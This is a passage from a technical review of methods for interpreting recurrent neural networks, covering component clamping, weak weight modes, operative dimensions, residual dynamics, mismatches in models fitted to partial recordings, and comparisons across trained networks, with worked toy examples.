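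Clamping one component at a time showed that variance predicts importance poorly. The agent needed components 1, 2 and 4, but it needed component 3, which carries speed, only at unfamiliar speeds. Component 6 accounts for 4.1% of the variance. Clamping it to zero barely affected the decoding of location but cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. Keeping only the components that help decode location would therefore have excluded component 6.

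The units that matter most also couldn't be identified from the components. Hawes and Nolan silenced each unit's recurrent output in turn and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. They could predictably shift the agent's stopping place by changing the activity of fewer than 2% of the units, chosen by this measure. They needed larger groups when they chose units by their weight in the leading components.

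### States the network never visits

A clamp can disrupt behaviour simply by putting the network in a state it would never reach otherwise. Suppose two ReLU units take the states (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) equally often. The first principal component lies along (1, −1) and accounts for 75% of the variance, and the second lies along (1, 1). Clamping the second component to zero changes (2, 0) to (1.67, −0.33). A ReLU unit can't produce a negative output, and while the clamp holds the second unit at −0.33, that unit's excitatory connections inhibit other units.

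Clamping can also hold coordinates at values that are each normal but never occur together. On a circular path around the origin, each coordinate passes through zero twice a lap, but holding both at zero puts the state at the origin, which the network never visits.

Hawes and Nolan checked for such problems when they clamped component 6. The state stayed on its original surface, and each unit's activity stayed within its usual range. For comparison, they multiplied all the recurrent weights by 1.1, which drove the activity far from that surface and reduced reward to 12.8%. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of clamping component 6. The comparison is weaker evidence about other clamps. When they set component 5 to zero, the simulation failed, so they have no result for that component.

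Every unit can be within its normal range while the combination is abnormal, as the circle shows. A stricter check is to measure, across all the units, how far each clamped state lies from the nearest state that the undisturbed network visits, and to compare this with the same distance for states from a fresh undisturbed run. If the clamped states are much farther away, a gentler intervention may help, such as copying the component's value from a similar moment in another run instead of holding it at its average. Barez and colleagues describe a related technique, the interchange intervention, which substitutes activations from one input into the run on another. Swapped values are realistic individually, but their combination with the rest of the state may still be new, so the distance check remains useful.

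It is also worth controlling for the size of the perturbation, as Park and Rusch did. If an equally large push along a randomly chosen direction in which the activity normally varies does as much damage as the clamp, the clamp's effect is only weak evidence that the clamped component matters in particular.

### What the weaker connections do

The clamping experiments show that the network uses its leading components, but they don't show which connections produce the motion. For that, Hawes and Nolan split the recurrent weights by singular value decomposition:

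W = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term, called a mode, reads the state along vᵢ and writes into it along uᵢ with strength sᵢ. On average, the first two modes were 5.2 times as strong as the mean of the others, and their writing directions closely matched the first two principal components. Given the low-rank theory described earlier, one might expect a few strong modes to be enough.

At the speeds used in training, a network rebuilt from the five strongest modes earned over 75% of rewards, though it stopped too often after the reward zone. Networks needed at least 224 modes to earn over 99%. At half the usual speed, even a network with 128 modes earned no rewards on uncued trials.

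To find out what the weaker modes contribute, the researchers simulated movement at a constant speed and changed the speed for a single step. Activity in the first two modes then no longer matched the agent's true location. In the full network, it matched again at the next step. When the researchers cut the weights to rank 2 just before that step, the error remained. With four modes, the network corrected part of the error, but it needed more than 224 to match the full network.

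A simplified model with two variables shows how a small, hidden correction can matter so much:

κ(t+1) = κ(t) + f(s(t)) − e(t)

e(t+1) = f(s(t)) − s(t)

Here s is the speed, κ is the estimated location and e is a correction. Let f(s) = s + 0.2(s − 3), so the network responds correctly to a speed of 3 but exaggerates any difference from 3. If the speed rises to 4 for one step, κ increases by 4.2, and the correction removes the extra 0.2 at the next step.

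Without e, an agent travelling at 1.5 would add only 1.2 to its estimate at each step. If it aimed to stop at 100, it would stop at 125. At a speed of 6, it would add 6.6 per step and stop at about 91. The reduced-rank networks erred in the same directions, tending to overshoot at half speed and stop early at double speed. If the speeds have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of e is 0.04, compared with about 3,300 for a location that ranges evenly over the track. PCA would therefore discard e, even though the agent couldn't generalise without it.

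In the trained network, many weak modes together produce this correction. Hawes and Nolan rewrote the weights as connections between modes, removed selected ones and tested the agent on uncued trials at half speed.

| Connections removed | Uncued reward |
|---|---|
| From mode 1 or mode 2 to itself | Fell to 0% |
| From a mode to itself, for mode 4 onwards | Unchanged |
| From later modes to mode 1 or mode 2 | Fell to 0% |
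| Into later modes | Stayed above 99% |

The first two modes therefore must sustain themselves to track location, and they need input from the weaker modes to stay accurate. The researchers found a similar correction when they trained an agent to navigate a maze. With 64 modes, the agent earned the maximum reward, but it took less efficient routes and its location was harder to decode than in the full network, differences that measuring reward alone would not have shown.

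These networks depend on their weaker modes, but the task may not require them. A network restricted to low rank from the start of training might learn another solution. The task also involves navigation, where an unpredictable input continually introduces errors. A network that generates a sequence from a constant input doesn't have these errors to correct, although it may need weak modes for other reasons.

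### Directions chosen by their effect

Singular value decomposition ranks modes by strength, but a mode's strength can differ greatly from its effect, as in the networks that Valente and colleagues fitted. A mode with a strength of 10 does nothing if the state never has a component along the mode's input direction, while one with a strength of 1 may move the state at every step. The 224 modes could therefore include many that the network doesn't need.

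Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, looked for a better ranking. They trained networks of 100 units, 20 per task, either to integrate one of two inputs selected by a context signal or to generate sine waves. Fewer than ten principal components accounted for over 95% of the variance in activity. Yet when they rebuilt the weight matrix from the strongest directions in the weights, the example networks needed 88 directions for integration and 86 for sine waves.

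Adding a direction sometimes made a network perform worse. One network handled a choice correctly at rank 60 but failed at rank 61. The extra direction had slightly changed the motion near the start of the trial, which sent the state to the wrong end point. Nothing later in the trial could correct the error.

Krause and colleagues therefore judged each direction by how much its removal changes the next step. If a is a direction of length 1, removing it from what the weights can write gives

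Ŵ = W − a aᵀW

If r is the list of unit activities, Δt is the length of a step and τ is the time constant of a unit, the next state changes by

Δf = (Δt/τ) |aᵀW r|

The effect is largest when a points along W r, the input that the recurrent connections deliver in that state. Directions perpendicular to W r have no effect there. The researchers collected the directions with the largest effects from many states along the network's paths and combined them into a ranked set called operative dimensions. For the writing side of the weights, this amounts to applying PCA without centring to W r instead of to the activity. The method still ranks directions by size, but by the size of the recurrent input during the task.

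With this ranking, 15 writing directions restored performance on the integration task and 29 restored it on the sine-wave task. With an analogous ranking of the directions that the weights read, restoring performance took 27 and 41 directions, respectively. The directions also showed that a network's computation differed more between contexts than between choices. Weights built from the states in one context performed poorly in the other, while weights built from the states leading to one choice worked comparatively well for the other.

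These small numbers don't necessarily contradict Hawes and Nolan's finding that networks need high rank. Krause and colleagues counted performance as restored once the error fell to four times that of the full network, a looser standard than 99% of rewards. They also sampled states from the same conditions they used to test the networks. When they sampled random states instead, the resulting directions worked much worse. Operative dimensions found at ordinary speeds could therefore miss the corrections a network needs at unfamiliar speeds.

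A direct comparison would be to apply this method to Hawes and Nolan's networks, using states from several speed distributions. If a few dozen operative dimensions were enough for the networks to perform accurately at all speeds, the weaker connections would matter, but the useful part of them would be much smaller than the figure of 224 modes suggests.

Activity in directions that encode no obvious task variable can also affect the computation. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* fits recurrent networks to large recordings of neurons during a decision task. It separates the dimensions that encode stimuli, choices and movements from the remaining perpendicular dimensions, and finds that activity in the latter drives the decision through temporary growth in activity. An analysis of the choice axis alone would show the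 state moving along that axis but miss the activity that drives it.

Research on language models also suggests that variance is a poor guide to function. According to Barez and colleagues, PCA did worse than most other methods in a recent benchmark of concept detection and steering (changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activity). The better methods included sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe each state with a few active features from a large set. PCA beat sparse autoencoders in some tests of where a model stores a concept, but it generally did worse than simple methods trained on labelled examples. Those methods can't discover a variable that nobody has labelled, so PCA remains useful for exploration. The benchmarks tested concepts in language models, so they don't show how well PCA would locate the variables in a small recurrent network.

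### The same path from another source

Even when a network clearly uses a path, the path may come from its input, like the loop driven by sine and cosine waves described earlier. Let R be a matrix that rotates the state by 18 degrees, and compare

Network A: h(t+1) = R h(t)

Network B: h(t+1) = u(t), where u(t) = Rᵗ⁺¹ h(0)

Network A has no input and network B has no recurrent connections, but they follow the same circle from the same starting state. Clamping the state would change the output of both networks in the same way, because the readout depends on the state in both. A network with any recurrent matrix M can follow this circle if its input is h(t+1) − M h(t), so a researcher can't infer the recurrent weights from the path without also knowing the input.

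The two networks respond differently to a brief push. In network A, a displacement δ becomes Rδ, then R²δ, and continues to rotate. In network B, it disappears after one step. Researchers can apply this test to any artificial network, but brains are much harder to push precisely.

Galgali, Sahani and Mante (2023), in *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, used natural variation in place of an artificial push. Mante defines a residual as the variability of the population's path across repetitions of the same task condition. If hₖ(t) is the state on trial k and h̄(t) is the average over repetitions, then

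δₖ(t) = hₖ(t) − h̄(t)

δₖ(t+1) ≈ A(t) δₖ(t)

An input that is identical on every trial affects only the average, so it does not appear in the residuals. If noise disturbs the states, the fitted matrix A(t) equals R for network A and zero for network B.

Galgali and colleagues applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that reported decisions with eye movements. The recurrent dynamics changed over time but were consistently stable. The population's path rotated strongly during the eye movements, and the analysis suggested that inputs from other brain areas drove this rotation. Someone looking only at a plot of the path could easily have concluded that the recurrent dynamics generated it.

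The method's result depends on the variation in the network's input. If network B's input contains a random part that keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, the network's residuals also persist, and the fit gives 0.9 instead of zero even though the network has no recurrent connections. But fitted residual dynamics also predict how the state will respond to a small push, so researchers can test them by experiment where such a push is possible.

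### Models fitted to some of the units

Neuroscientists often fit a recurrent network to recorded activity and then look for fixed points in the fitted model. Even if the fit is close, the original circuit may produce the neural trajectories differently, especially if most of its neurons were not recorded.

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) tested this with two artificial networks that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, whose weight matrix has one eigenvalue equal to 1. The other was a feedforward chain of activity patterns, whose weight matrix has only zero eigenvalues, so it can hold the total only until the signal reaches the end of the chain.

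The researchers recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both appeared to be line attractors. A common score for line attractors is log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants. A score above 1 counts as evidence of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest pattern in each lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, but for the chain this slow pattern was an artefact of the fit.

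The error arises because a model with five variables can pass a signal through only a few stages. To retain the signal for longer, it needs an eigenvalue close to 1. Qian and colleagues also analysed linear networks driven by noise. If the original network was an approximate line attractor with symmetric connections, a model fitted to a small fraction of its units still reproduced the attractor. Models of feedforward and some low-rank networks contained attractors that the networks lacked, and for nonlinear networks, these false attractors included fixed points and limit cycles. Finding a line attractor in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has one.

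Perturbing a network can distinguish a feedforward chain from a line attractor. Consider a chain of 100 units in which each unit copies the previous one at every step. A readout sums all the units, so it equals the sum of the inputs from the last 100 steps. If a researcher adds 0.01 to every unit, the readout rises by 1, then falls steadily to 0.5 after 50 steps and to zero after 100. In a perfect line attractor, the change caused by a push along the line would last indefinitely.

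Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, but fitting a small model to a few principal components brings the problem back, because later stages of a chain may lie in the discarded components. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes another difficulty with small samples. An estimate of a hidden variable from very few neurons could be far from the true value, even if a researcher knew exactly how each recorded neuron contributes to it. If the contributions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, an average over 10 neurons has a typical error of 0.32, compared with 0.1 for 100 neurons.

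Knowing the wiring can prevent some of these mistakes. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit, in which one group of neurons depends on structured input from another. A model with unrestricted connections largely missed this input and replaced it with false recurrent dynamics inside the receiving group. A second model was given the possible connections between the groups, but not their strengths, and it recovered the signs and relative sizes of the interactions. The researchers then pushed both models into an extreme state and watched them relax. The unrestricted model oscillated when it shouldn't have and decayed at the wrong rate, while the restricted model closely followed the true circuit.

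This example also shows why a model's fit to normal activity isn't enough to validate its dynamics. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which provides simulated data and quality measures for such models, warns that accurate reconstruction of neural activity can be an unreliable sign that a model has the right dynamics. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a standard model neuron and tested whether they recovered its hidden states and dynamics. It concludes that, for the models it tested, recovering the hidden states doesn't guarantee that a model has the right mechanism either.

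### Comparing networks trained on one task

If many networks trained separately on a task reach the same solution, a researcher can be more confident that the solution reflects the task rather than the accidents of one training run. Whether the networks seem to share a solution depends on what the researcher compares. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* compared several network designs on tasks that included memory, sine waves and context-dependent integration. The shapes of the networks' activity depended strongly on their design, but the arrangement of fixed points and the paths between them was often the same, as were the approximate linear dynamics around those points.

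Comparisons of shape can therefore exaggerate differences between networks, but they can also miss them. Two networks may trace identical circles while one takes 20 steps per lap and the other takes 40. Dynamical similarity analysis, which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares motion instead. It first combines each state with several earlier ones into a longer list z(t), which helps to capture nonlinear or partly hidden dynamics. It then fits a matrix to each network's motion,

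z(t+1) ≈ A z(t)

and measures the distance between two networks as

d = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ Cᵀ‖

Here C can be any rotation or reflection, so the result doesn't depend on which units carry the activity. Without the added earlier states, the matrices for the two circles rotate by 18 and 9 degrees per step, and d is about 0.22. Two networks whose activity travels around the same circle at the same speed but in opposite directions have a distance of zero, because a reflection turns one into the other.

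This measure describes motion along the recorded paths, regardless of what produced it. It gives a distance of zero between networks A and B above, although one generates its own rotation and the other only follows its input. To distinguish them, a researcher has to include the input in the analysis or compare how the networks respond to a perturbation.

Networks can also have the same fixed points and still compute differently. For example, a network can add up a signal in one context and ignore it in another, using a line attractor in both. A pulse of the signal first moves the state by a vector i. The lasting movement along the line is then s·i, where the selection vector s depends on the recurrent dynamics. This vector appeared earlier as the left eigenvector in the networks that classify reviews.

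| | Relevant context | Irrelevant context | Lasting movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that changes its recurrent dynamics | i = (0, 1), s = (1, 1) | i = (0, 1), s = (1, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| Network that changes its input | i = (1, 0), s = (1, 0) | i = (0, 1), s = (1, 0) | 1 and 0 |

The final positions along the line are the same for both networks. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* provides a framework for comparing such solutions in brains and artificial networks. It found that the speed at which relevant evidence was selected varied smoothly from one subject to another, but its recordings weren't enough to determine whether the recurrent dynamics or the sensory inputs changed with context. In an artificial network, a researcher can calculate s and i separately from the weights and the current state.

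How similar trained networks appear also depends on which ones the researcher examines. Hawes and Nolan trained 162 networks of different sizes and designs, and about half earned more than 95% of the available reward. The clamping results were similar across 92 successful networks, so they don't depend on a single training run. But a researcher who trained only a few networks on Ghazizadeh and Ching's memory task could easily have found only one of the four mechanisms.
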